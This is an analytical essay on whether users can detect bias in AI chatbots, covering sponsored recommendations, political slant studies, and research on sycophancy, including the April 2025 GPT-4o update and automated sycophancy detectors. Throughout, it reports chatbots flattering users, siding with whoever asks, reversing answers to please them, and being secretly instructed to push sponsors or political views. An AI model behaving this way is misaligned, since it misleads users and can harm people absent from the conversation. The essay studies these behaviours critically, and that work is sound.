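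The promise about the answers is much harder for a user to check, because one answer can't show what ChatGPT would have recommended without advertising. An outsider could compare several hundred vacuum cleaner recommendations from before a manufacturer starts advertising with as many from afterwards, but a change in the model between the two periods could also produce a difference. None of this is evidence that OpenAI breaks its promise, but customers have to take it on trust.

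The advertisements also depend on what the user has said. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* explains that one of OpenAI's models turns the conversation into search queries, which the system uses to find advertisements to enter in an auction. Someone who asks about a trip to Yosemite and then about a brand of shoes might see an advertisement for hiking shoes. If personalisation is on, the model also uses past conversations. A panel called "About this ad" gives the reason the user saw it.

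OpenAI has also introduced agents that represent a brand. Digiday's *OpenAI’s new business agents give brands a free way into the conversation* reports that a business can publish an agent with its own label, which customers reach through ChatGPT's ordinary recommendations or through a paid placement. The same agent answers in either case. Search Engine Roundtable reported that by late November, eligible businesses outside the United States could publish one too. A customer who opens a shoe company's agent should expect it to recommend that company's shoes, so the bias is obvious from the start, though the labelled bookshop suggests that it could still be persuasive.

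### Preferences spread over months

Salvi and colleagues observed one shopping session per person, and they point out that repeated use could build either trust or suspicion. Their study also didn't test a lasting commercial preference. The software drew a new sponsored book for every request, so the promoted books had no publisher or author in common. Participants could notice that the chatbot was promoting books, but no company was consistently favoured for them to detect.

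A real chatbot might have the same sponsor for months, which would give a customer a pattern to find. Suppose she asks for one recommendation a week, always among five equally good brands, and the chatbot picks its sponsor 30% of the time instead of 20%. With the usual error rates, the one-group formula gives 137 recommendations, so she would need more than two and a half years to detect the bias. She would also have to know which brand to watch, and the chatbot's operator would probably replace the model before she finished.

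The chatbot could also push hard only now and then. Imagine that it uses the bookshop's persuasion in five of her 52 weekly sessions, and merely puts the sponsored product first in the other 47. If the experiment's rates applied to her all year (a big assumption), she would notice bias in

47 × 0.107 + 5 × 0.223 = 6.1

sessions, compared with 5.6 if the chatbot never pushed at all. She couldn't learn anything from a difference that small. But the five sessions would lead her to choose 5 × (0.612 − 0.268) = 1.7 more sponsored products a year, which is 1.7 million more across a million customers like her.

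An assistant that buys things by itself would leave her with even less to compare. She might see only what it bought, while people in the bookshop always saw the other four books too. Digiday's *OpenAI hasn’t ruled out ads in ‘dots’, its always-on AI assistant* describes a product that learns a household's preferences, makes suggestions without being asked and, in the United States, can pay for purchases. Customers can follow their dot's current tasks in an activity view. OpenAI says that it doesn't use information from dots to target advertisements, and that it is working on the unsponsored product before considering where advertisements might go.

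## Chatbots with a political slant

In the bookshop, the researchers knew how often an unbiased customer would choose a sponsored book. Nobody can calculate such a baseline for an answer about the death penalty. In 2025 Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, political scientists at Dartmouth and Stanford, used the judgement of ordinary Americans instead.

Researchers put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, on subjects such as school vouchers and birthright citizenship. Americans then compared the answers in pairs and judged their slant without knowing which models had written them. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people, or about 18 each.

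*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that raters thought nearly all the models leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw this slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats saw it in seven, though Republicans thought it was stronger. Raters thought OpenAI's models were the most slanted, about four times as much as Google's, followed by those of Elon Musk's company, xAI. Google's and DeepSeek's models were on average statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

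Some of this slant was easy to see in a single answer. One of Alibaba's models wrote that the United States should abolish the death penalty because it gives people no second chance, and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. Raters called the answer left-leaning.

The researchers also tried instructing the models to be neutral. Raters found the new answers less slanted, Republicans especially, and thought the answers were better. A Google model's neutral answer about the death penalty gave strong arguments for both sides and concluded there was no widespread consensus. Neutral answers also used words like "balance" and "complex" more often, so raters may have been responding partly to the cautious tone.

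### Slant in one answer and slant on average

The ratings show that people can see slant in political answers, but they don't show that a user would notice a model's slant over time. Raters didn't know which model wrote which answer, so they couldn't form an impression of any one model. The researchers found the systematic bias by averaging thousands of ratings.

Averaging many ratings can reveal a slant that hardly any individual would see. Suppose that, of the people who see a slant in a model's answers, 52% say it leans left and 48% say it leans right. You could learn almost nothing from one rater's verdict, but by the one-group formula from the opening section, 4,905 ratings are enough to distinguish this from an even split. The real requirement would be higher, because ratings from the same person aren't independent. The study collected about 7,500 ratings per model, and OpenAI's models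 were probably more visibly slanted than in this example.

Telling a chatbot to be neutral could make a slant harder to notice. If the chatbot always presents both sides but usually gives the left the better example, each answer will look balanced on its own.

Agreement between the parties makes the ratings more credible, since Democrats have no obvious partisan reason to say that a model's answers favour their own side. But both parties can be wrong, because they might see slant in an accurate statement of fact. Hall also told Harrison that an answer people think is neutral may not be factually correct. His later essay, *AI's Political Architecture*, gives an example from February 2024, when a user asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's tweeted memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and the answer was that it was up to each individual to decide.

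The essay also reports new ratings of the major models available by late summer 2025. Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of five models, and Republicans saw more of it than Democrats did in all five. Both groups judged the same models, so by any single standard at least one group misjudged the slant. But Hall thinks contested political questions have no ground truth, so the ratings can't show which group was wrong. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers rated as unslanted, but people may call an answer unslanted because they agree with it.

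### Planting a political bias

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) studied people using a chatbot to make up their minds rather than rating its answers. They had 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats discuss political questions with GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions made the model liberal for some participants and conservative for others, and a control group used a neutral version. The researchers didn't tell participants about the possible bias until the end.

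The planted bias was strong. When the researchers gave the three versions a political quiz, the neutral one refused to take a stance on 76% of the questions, the conservative one on 6%, and the liberal one on none. An attentive participant could probably have seen the bias in a single conversation.

In the first task, participants gave their opinions on two obscure ideas before and after asking the chatbot about them. Conservatives usually support one of the ideas, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end, and liberals usually support the other, such as building multifamily housing. Most people used the chatbot like a search engine, and 80.7% of the opening messages simply asked what the idea was.

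The conservative model made both Democrats and Republicans less favourable to the liberal ideas than the neutral model did. The liberal model made both less favourable to the conservative ideas. The other cases often left little room for an effect. Republicans already liked the conservative ideas, and the neutral model made people more favourable to the liberal ones, so the liberal model did not increase their support further. A model that doesn't take sides on a quiz can therefore still move opinions in one direction.

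The second task asked people to imagine they were a mayor dividing money between four services. They submitted a budget to the chatbot, discussed its feedback, and then submitted a final version. The largest changes were among people whose chatbot opposed their party:

| Service | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 points | +5.0 points |
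| Welfare | −2.7 points | +3.4 points |
| Public safety | +3.0 points | −6.6 points |
| Veteran services | +5.5 points | −1.8 points |

These are average changes in each service's share of the money, and all except the last are too large to be explained by chance. About 48% of participants invited the chatbot's advice by asking what it thought of the budget.

Fisher and colleagues also had a GPT-4 model classify the rhetoric in these conversations, and found no significant difference between the three versions in their use of persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority or repetition. The versions differed in emphasis, with the conservative one focusing on the safety of citizens and the sacrifices of veterans, and the liberal one on a more equitable society. A participant looking for manipulative rhetoric might therefore have found about as much of it in the neutral version as in the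 other two.

### Recognising the bias

Of the people who used a biased model, 54% later said it was likely or definitely biased. The question was only whether the model was biased, so the figure doesn't show how many could identify the direction of the bias.

Fisher and colleagues were interested only in missed biases, so their analysis did not account for false alarms. It treated everyone in the control group alike, whatever they had said about bias.

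More surprisingly, people who noticed the bias seemed to be influenced as much as people who didn't. Fisher and colleagues found no significant effect of noticing in either task. But this is a correlation, because the researchers could choose which model people used, not who noticed its bias. Someone whose chatbot gave unusually slanted answers was probably more likely both to notice the bias and to be influenced by it, which could hide a real benefit of noticing. Noticing could also look more useful than it was, because a person who had already rejected the chatbot's advice might call it biased for that reason.

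The study was also small for this purpose. About 94 Democrats used a biased model, and 51 of them noticed the bias. By the standard formula for comparing two averages, a comparison of those 51 with the 43 who didn't notice has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least 0.58 standard deviations. The researchers warn that they may have had too few people.

Participants who said they knew more about AI than the general population seemed to be slightly less influenced. The result was clear only among Democrats discussing conservative ideas (p = .01). Two of the budget comparisons were borderline, at p = .08 and p = .09. With two opinion topics and four services for each party, there were 12 comparisons in all. If AI knowledge made no difference and the 12 tests were independent, at least one would still reach p = .01 about 11% of the time.

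This too is a correlation. Democrats who claimed more knowledge were about six years younger on average than other Democrats, and Republicans who claimed more were better educated than other Republicans. Either difference might explain the result, and people who say they know a lot about AI don't necessarily know which way a particular chatbot leans. Fisher and colleagues suggest AI education as a remedy, but this evidence only justifies testing it.

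### Warnings that worked

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment that assigned people to read a warning about bias, since people can't be assigned to notice it. The study involved 2,144 Americans and used GPT-4.1. Each participant held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. The chatbot had three exchanges to talk the participant out of the belief and was told to be as persuasive as possible without making up evidence.

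Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. The control group read nothing about bias. The second group read a general warning that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to balance them. The third group read that ChatGPT's training data might tilt it towards the party they opposed, so Republicans read about a liberal skew and Democrats about a right-wing one. The fourth group read the same warning as the third, along with facts about the politics of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from the party they opposed, either Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi.

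Participants rated their agreement with the mistaken belief from 0 to 4, before and after:

| Group | Average change in agreement | Loss of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | −1.20 | |
| Warning of bias towards the other party | −0.93 | 23% |
| The same, with Altman's politics | −0.86 | 28% |

The general warning had no detectable effect on the chatbot's influence. The two partisan warnings reduced that influence but left most of it intact. Among people who saw no warning, 34.4% gave up the belief completely, compared with 22.1% of those who read the strongest warning.

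People who read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more than the control group, although DiGiuseppe and Robison had expected that the warnings might lead people to make less effort or dismiss the chatbot's arguments. This warning seems to have worked by making people defend their beliefs, which they can do without examining the evidence more carefully.

### Why the two experiments differ

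The results conflict less than they seem to. The strongest warning changed people's final beliefs by 0.22 standard deviations. Fisher and colleagues had 94 Democrats, far too few to detect an effect of that size reliably, so noticing the bias might have helped their participants just as much.

The experiments also told people different things. DiGiuseppe and Robison's partisan warnings told every reader which way the chatbot leaned and gave them a reason to feel that it was against them. In the other experiment, many of the people who noticed a bias were using a chatbot that favoured their own party, so they had less reason to resist it. The general warning is closer to just noticing that something is biased, and it didn't help either. The warning to people using biased autocomplete also failed, and the researchers who gave it had no reason to present the assistant as a political opponent.

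People may also find it easier to resist an argument when they have a belief to defend. The economics chatbot openly attacked an opinion that the participant had just stated. Fisher and colleagues chose subjects that few people had thought about, and someone who has to ask what covenant marriage means has no earlier opinion to defend. A slanted explanation may become the basis of her opinion even if she suspects the slant. No one has tested this possibility by giving the same warning in both situations.

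### The cost of a warning

Resisting a chatbot is useful only if it is wrong or biased. Here the chatbot was arguing for the consensus among economists and had instructions to be truthful, so the warnings probably made people less accurate. For every 100 people who read the strongest one, about 12 fewer gave up their mistaken belief. (A reader who disagrees with economists about rent control may not regret this.)

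The warnings also created false alarms. After reading them, both Democrats and Republicans were more likely to say that ChatGPT was biased against them, although both groups used the same model with the same instructions and it can't have been biased against both parties overall. The drop in persuasion also didn't seem to depend on whether the belief fitted the person's party. For example, a Republican who supported rent control could read that ChatGPT leaned left and then see it make a free-market case against rent control. Warned Republicans in this position still seem to have resisted the argument, though it was hardly evidence of left-wing bias.

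People who read the strongest warning also trusted AI chatbots in general slightly less (by 0.10 standard deviations) and were less willing to let one challenge their opinions again (by 0.20). Politicians can have the same effect when they attack chatbots as partisan, whether or not the accusation is true. A false accusation may therefore stop people learning from an accurate answer as much as a correct warning does.

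Whether warning users about political slant is worthwhile depends on how much a chatbot influences them when nobody has told it to persuade. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned voters to discuss a policy issue with a model. When the researchers told the model to argue for one side, attitudes shifted by over 10 percentage points more than in ordinary conversations. They detected no persuasive effect in the ordinary conversations, and could rule out any effect as large as the minimum they had decided in advance would matter. If that result is typical, warning everyone about an ordinary chatbot's mild slant would protect them from very little in any one conversation, and might lead them to miss some useful corrections. Months of conversations could have a different effect.

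A good warning would reduce the influence of a biased chatbot but not that of a fair one. To test this, researchers would have to give the same warning to users of both, which neither experiment did.

### Disputes over measurement

Warning users correctly about a model's slant also requires measuring it, and the methods disagree. Hall objects that OpenAI and Anthropic have used their own models as judges in studies of those same models' political bias. He reports that such judges often disagree with the American public about what is slanted. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models frequently label neutral news articles as left-leaning. A judge model that made this error would raise false alarms about left-wing bias, consistently enough to look reliable.

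Other methods don't rely on people's overall impressions. A report from the Manhattan Institute compares AI systems' wording with the language of Republican and Democratic legislators. This comparison can detect a preference for one party's vocabulary that a reader would be unlikely to notice in one answer.

In June 2026 The Washington Post put Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's questions to newer models and limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter checked whether each answer gave a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning one or both. Schaul's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) reports that 80% of the answers from OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the figures for the other models, which range from 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.8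 at 43%.

The word limit makes a slant easier to see, because a model that could mention both sides in 200 words and lean only in its emphasis may have to drop one side in 30. Anthropic complained that the test didn't reflect how most people use Claude, and OpenAI and Google said they couldn't reproduce the findings. The scoring is also open to question. When asked whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources, only Gemini offered an argument in favour. The other models' answers are poor evidence of left-wing bias, since plenty of conservatives also oppose wars of conquest. The Decoder adds that on some topics the right-leaning position conflicts with the scientific consensus.

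xAI's Grok shows how much the method can matter. In Hall's late-summer ratings, Americans judged it the most left-wing of the major models. In the Post's test, it gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, though it gave left-leaning ones more often still. Aldahoul and colleagues, who asked models to answer survey questions as if they were American voters, found that Grok models were on average the most conservative. These tests used different versions of Grok, so some of the disagreement may be real change, but a user who looked up Grok's slant could find support for almost any answer.

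### What an average can hide

Aldahoul and colleagues argue that a single political score is misleading. The 2026 revision of their paper compares 43 models with members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and voters. On the main partisan scale for Congress, most models looked moderate. Compared with voters, every model was on the Democratic side, and some were to the left of the average strong Democrat. The same model can therefore look moderate or very liberal depending on the comparison group. The researchers avoid the term "political bias" because it implies a neutral point that nobody has defined.

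They also claim that apparently moderate models hold strongly partisan positions that cancel out. Mistral Large, for example, was liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing. Their own figures suggest that such cancelling is limited, since about half of the models' positions on particular issues were further left than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3% were further right than the average strong Republican's.

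Their measure of inconsistency supports the same conclusion. They scored each of 46 survey answers as +1 if conservative and −1 if liberal, then calculated the variance. The variance is 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of liberal answers, so it is 1 for an even split and 0 when all the answers are on the same side. The models averaged 0.60, equivalent to about 82% of answers on one side, while the median voter scored 0.79, or about 73%. The models were therefore more consistent than most voters and about as consistent as strong partisans.

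Even so, the exceptions affect what users can detect. Someone who asked Mistral Large only about policing might conclude that it was conservative, and she would be right about the answers she had read. A warning that the model leaned left would mislead her about those answers.

An average can also hide a deliberate change to one topic. In the Post's test, Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on transgender rights, which matched Musk's own. The Decoder suspects that someone intervened, though the answer alone can't prove it. Changing one answer out of 30 moves a model's average by only about 3 percentage points. A user who asked about transgender rights could easily see which side Grok took, but couldn't tell from that answer that Grok usually took the other side.

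## Chatbots that flatter and agree

A chatbot with a political slant eventually annoys users who disagree with its answers. A sycophantic chatbot's answers favour whoever is asking, so the people they are unfair to usually never see the conversation.

Suppose a woman who was late for work returned her sister's car with an empty tank, and her sister is angry. The woman asks a chatbot whether she was in the wrong. It replies that she was under pressure, that she brought the car back on time, and that her sister could have been more understanding. A sensible friend might say the same, so the answer alone doesn't show whether she deserved the support. It would help to know what the chatbot would have told her sister. If it would have agreed with the sister that returning the car with an empty tank was inconsiderate, it sides with whoever is asking.

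Researchers can make that comparison. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) describes a test that gives a model two accounts of the same conflict, one from each side, and counts how often it clears both people. This is a counterfactual test that changes who tells the story. The woman could try it by posing as her sister, though she might find it hard to describe the quarrel as her sister would.

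She could also count how often the chatbot takes her side, but then she would need to know how often she is in the right. Suppose it supports her in 87% of her quarrels. Under the one-group formula from the opening section, she needs about 12 quarrels to detect the bias if she thinks she is right half the time, but 233 if she thinks she is right 80% of the time. People who think they are usually right are therefore less likely to find the chatbot's support suspicious.

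### How often models side with the user

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a paper in the journal Science, reports how often 11 models approved of what users said they had done or planned to do. The researchers used three collections of text, including posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong:

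| What the models responded to | Number | Approval from humans | Average approval from models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday advice questions | 3,027 | 39% | 87% |
| Reddit posts whose writers the community had blamed | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements describing harmful actions | 6,560 | Not compared | 47% |

The paper's headline figure is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This must mean 49 percentage points, because the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero, and a percentage increase from zero can't be calculated. On the everyday questions, the models' rate was more than twice the humans' rate.

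These rates leave out answers with no explicit verdict. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), shows that this excluded 57% to 86% of the models' answers to the everyday questions, depending on the model, and 68% of people's answers. When all answers are counted, nine of the 11 models still explicitly approved more often than people did, though some by a much smaller margin. Claude Sonnet 3.7, for instance, approved 552 times, disapproved 151 times and did neither 2,315 times.

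The Reddit figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The sample included only posts whose writers the community had blamed, so the human rate of clearing them was zero by design. The models had to choose between two verdicts, and a model choosing at random would have cleared the writer 50% of the time. To tell sycophancy from poor judgement, readers would also need to know how often the models blamed people whom the community had cleared.

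All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones can be sycophantic too. When Naveed and Fain tested GPT-5.4-mini on questions about language research, it agreed with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time. The rate was 54.8% when they told it to put accuracy before agreement.

A user can see approval in a single answer but may not see that it's excessive. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* suggests that neutral, academic wording hides the excess. One user asked whether it was wrong to have pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model replied that his actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. It never said he was right, and a reader who wanted to be forgiven could easily take it for a balanced assessment.

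### What one conversation changed

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined they had written a Reddit post and read one reply, which either approved or disapproved of what the writer had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight exchanges. The chatbot had hidden instructions to treat the user's behaviour either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

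After the live chats, people who had used the approving chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The written replies had larger effects. Even so, people rated the approving replies better, trusted their source more and were more likely to want to use it again.

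These differences overstate the effect of sycophancy compared with fair advice, because the other chatbot condemned everybody. Eight exchanges with it may have made people feel guiltier than a balanced adviser would have, which could account for some of the gap. The experiments had no neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often read "neutral" replies as approval, which also makes sycophancy hard to spot.

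In one experiment, researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI system. People trusted the supposed AI less, but the reply influenced them just as much. Dan Jurafsky, the senior researcher, told Stanford that users know models flatter them, but don't know that this makes them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic". If he is right, many users have noticed that chatbots are sycophantic but don't resist it when it happens to them.

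In the live chats, fewer than one in ten of the approving chatbot's messages suggested considering the other person's view, while the disapproving chatbot suggested it much more often. The omission was a clue that a user could notice in a single conversation, but someone busy explaining her own side has little reason to look for it.

### Equal ratings from separate groups

Stanford also reports that participants considered the sycophantic and non-sycophantic chatbots objective "at the same rate". It says this "suggests that users could not distinguish when an AI was acting overly agreeable", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

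Each participant used only one version of the chatbot, so the study didn't test whether people who saw both could tell them apart. The result is still relevant because ordinary users also have no second version to compare with. But it shows only that people with the approving chatbot were about as likely to call it objective as other participants were to call theirs objective.

In the 2025 version of the paper, the researchers asked participants to write down their impressions and used GPT-4o to pick out the responses that described the AI as objective or unbiased. These made up 7% of responses about the sycophantic AI and 8% of responses about the other, a difference that could easily be chance. Cheng and colleagues call this a limited exploratory analysis, because people may have thought the AI was objective without writing it down. The figures therefore don't show how objective more than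 90% of participants thought the AI was.

The comparison has another problem. Neither chatbot in the live chats was objective, because one always took the user's side and the other always opposed it. If every participant had judged perfectly, nobody would have called either chatbot objective, and the two rates would have been equal. We would also expect equal rates if participants detected no bias at all, so we can't tell from equal rates whether people detect it.

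The better evidence that people missed the bias is that some praised a chatbot as fair and unbiased when it had been instructed to approve of them. Cheng and colleagues also found that the sycophantic reply had a stronger effect on people who thought its source was objective. To measure detection more directly, researchers could ask people to predict what the chatbot would have told the other person in the conflict.

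### Agreement that looks like neutrality

Three other experiments, by Steve Rathje and colleagues, did ask people about bias. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes them. In each, between 1,019 and 1,183 people discussed subjects such as gun control with a chatbot that affirmed their opinion or with one that questioned it. They tended to rate the agreeable chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeable one as highly biased.

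These were again separate groups, but their ratings differed, and in the opposite direction from what we would expect if participants had detected sycophancy. Both chatbots were biased if the standard is that a chatbot should treat both sides of the gun debate alike. Participants seem to have used their own opinion as the standard, much as the people with biased autocomplete were more likely to object when they disagreed with it.

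The agreeable chatbots made people more extreme in their opinions and more certain of them. The third experiment tested validation and one-sided facts separately. The facts accounted for most of the change in opinions, while validation accounted for people's enjoyment of the chat. Someone who guards against sycophancy by ignoring compliments may therefore still be swayed by one-sided facts.

A chatbot can even be sycophantic in its choice of examples. In an experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to work out the rule behind sequences of numbers, which was that all the numbers were even. Suppose someone guesses that the numbers must go up by two. If a chatbot then offers 8, 10, 12, its example fits both the real rule and the wrong guess. A random example of the real rule, such as 4, 18, 10, would expose the mistake. An ordinary GPT chatbot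 behaved much like one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Of the people given random examples instead, 29.5% found the rule, nearly five times the rate with the ordinary chatbot. No single example from the chatbot was false or flattering, so this case is similar to that of the vacuum cleaners.

Naveed and Fain found a milder preference for agreement. They assigned 200 people to discuss subjects such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of the same model. People rated the version that put accuracy first as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and as less trustworthy than the default. Their ratings of the most sycophantic version and the default didn't differ significantly. Yet in a separate test, where a simulated user kept pushing for wrong answers to factual questions, the default was 59.6% accurate and the most sycophantic version was 8.7% accurate.

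People were discussing matters of opinion, so they had little chance to see the model abandon a correct answer. The result therefore doesn't mean that they overlooked a collapse in accuracy. With about 50 people per version, the study would also probably have missed any difference in ratings smaller than half a standard deviation.

People can recognise sycophancy when researchers ask about it directly. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports that people rated highly sycophantic chatbots as far more sycophantic than less sycophantic ones, by 2.32 standard deviations. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), participants also perceived an agreeing chatbot and a neutral one as the researchers intended.

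These results are compatible with Rathje's. A person can notice that a chatbot agrees with everything she says and still think it agrees because she is right. She can notice the agreement fairly easily when researchers have made the chatbot extremely agreeable, but to recognise bias she also has to suspect that the agreement is unwarranted.

### How Reddit users test their chatbots

Some people suspect chatbots of sycophancy and have found ways to check for it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied discussions on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT from the second half of 2025. They searched for 73 keywords related to sycophancy and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from 54,014 users.

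The simplest sign was the wording. Users complained of answers that opened by calling an ordinary question beautiful or phenomenal, which anyone can see in one answer. Other methods went further:

- Some users submitted material whose quality they already knew. One, who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up, proposed deliberately bad business ideas and reported that it approved of them all.
- Some posed as a different person to see whether the answer changed.
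- Some reframed the question. One advised asking for the benefits and drawbacks of bananas rather than whether they might be causing an allergy, so that the wording didn't reveal the answer the user expected.
- Some gave the same request to Claude or Gemini, or compared different versions of ChatGPT.

Testing a chatbot with material whose quality the user already knows is especially efficient because the user has a standard to judge the answer against. The person with the start-up knew that the ideas were bad, whereas the woman with the borrowed car doesn't know how much support she deserves. One such test can show that the chatbot has praised something worthless, but it takes several to show that it usually does. Posing as someone else and reframing are home-made counterfactual tests, and they overcome the main difficulty by producing an answer the user would otherwise never have seen.

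The Reddit study can't show how many users could do this, because people who post about flattery on a ChatGPT forum have already noticed it or heard about it, and those who never noticed it have no reason to post about it. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the study for the claim that users are unlikely to notice sycophancy, but a collection of complaints about sycophancy can't support that claim either.

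Noshin and colleagues also didn't check whether the posters were right. One user saw ChatGPT contradict itself on subjects from dental care to car repairs and concluded that it was trying to please. But a model can give different answers to the same question by chance, so the user may have been mistaken. If a second chatbot criticises a plan that the first praised, that doesn't prove the first was sycophantic, since the second may be too harsh.

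Some users who noticed the sycophancy didn't want to resist it. The researchers used word lists to estimate that about 10% of the discussion was positive about sycophancy or related behaviour, and that roughly the same share expressed serious concern. Several people said ChatGPT's validation had helped them through a crisis. Among those who objected, some wrote custom instructions asking for criticism, and others said they skipped the compliments.

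### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users detected sycophancy on a much larger scale in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI has explained how its checks missed the problem.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and notes that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

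The company had three kinds of evidence before the launch:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off |

None of the tests required before a launch measured sycophancy. The expert testers didn't name it either, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. In this reference's terms, they had noticed something but not identified it. OpenAI gave the good numbers more weight than the testers' vague feeling.

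The trial could hardly have exposed the problem. When a user gives a thumbs-up to an answer that praises her poem, the rating records that she liked the answer but not whether the poem deserved the praise, so adding up thousands of such ratings only makes the model look better.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* describes users noticing that ChatGPT agreed with them "on all kinds of prompts", including ones that called for pushback. One person in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, complained of "absurd, unearned praise". OpenAI says it was clear by Sunday that the model wasn't behaving as intended. The company changed the model's hidden instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. By 30 April the blogger Simon Willison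 (2025) had heard from several journalists wanting to write about the problem.

User complaints may not have been the only reason for the reversal, since OpenAI says it was also monitoring early usage and internal signals. But in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), OpenAI thanked "everyone who's spoken up about this".

This bias was unusually easy to detect for three reasons. It was strong enough to see in one answer. It appeared suddenly, so regular users could compare the new answers with those they remembered from the week before. And people posted examples publicly, where others could see ChatGPT calling many different people brilliant.

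The episode doesn't show that a typical user would have noticed. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so if only one in 100,000 had complained, there would have been 5,000 complaints, enough to expose a problem even if nearly everyone else liked the compliments.

Users who objected to the update may also have missed the ordinary level of sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, months before the update. When it gave an explicit verdict on an everyday question, it approved of the user's actions 91% of the time. Users seem to have objected to a sudden increase after getting used to a level that was already high.

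Memory is also unreliable for comparing versions. One Reddit user in Noshin and colleagues' study recalled the April release of GPT-4o as objective and later versions as too agreeable. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account, unless the user meant a version from earlier in April.

### Automatic alerts

Software might flag sycophancy that users miss. Jiang and colleagues tested whether a program can recognise it from a single reply, without being given the question or the name of the model.

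They studied one narrow form of sycophancy, in which a model reverses its answer because the user prefers the opposite. They asked each model 30 times whether something, such as cleaning up after pets, was good or bad, and kept the topic if at least 80% of the answers agreed. Then, in new conversations, they stated a preference for the opposite view without giving any argument, and asked again 30 times. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it switched to the user's side.

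With 600 topics and 17 models, this produced 290,460 labelled answers. The share of reversals ranged from 5% for Gemini 3 Flash to 56% for Mistral 7B, and more capable models generally reversed less often.

The best detector, a small language model trained on these labels, was right 64.7% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. It did much better on Mistral's models (80.3%) than on OpenAI's (62.3%) or Google's (54.2%). Jiang and colleagues also tested two general-purpose models as detectors without training them for the task, and these scored 55.3% and 51.9%. Every method scored close to chance on replies from GPT-5.6-Luna, the newest OpenAI model in the study.

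An alert with this accuracy would mostly be wrong. OpenAI's models reversed in about 12% of the answers. Suppose the detector is right 62.3% of the time on both sycophantic and other answers. Of every 100 answers, it would correctly flag

12 × 0.623 = 7.5

and wrongly flag

88 × 0.377 = 33.2

so fewer than one alert in five would be correct. A user would soon learn to ignore it, or would come to distrust answers that were perfectly sound.

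Detectors also have trouble with models they haven't seen before. Jiang and colleagues scored detectors by the chance that they rank a random sycophantic answer above a random honest one, so 50% is again guessing. A detector trained on one company's models averaged 66.7% on models from the same company and 59.5% on models from others. A detector trained on nine open models at once scored 79.5% on OpenAI's models, but that was a separate test, so the scores are probably not comparable.

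Real sycophancy may be easier to catch than these figures suggest, because ordinary chatbots freely use phrases such as "I like your choice". The researchers kept detectors from relying on such phrases by telling the models not to mention the user or the user's preference at the start of a reply. But the detectors learned only to recognise reversed opinions, so they may not work on excessive praise or emotional validation, which the study left out.

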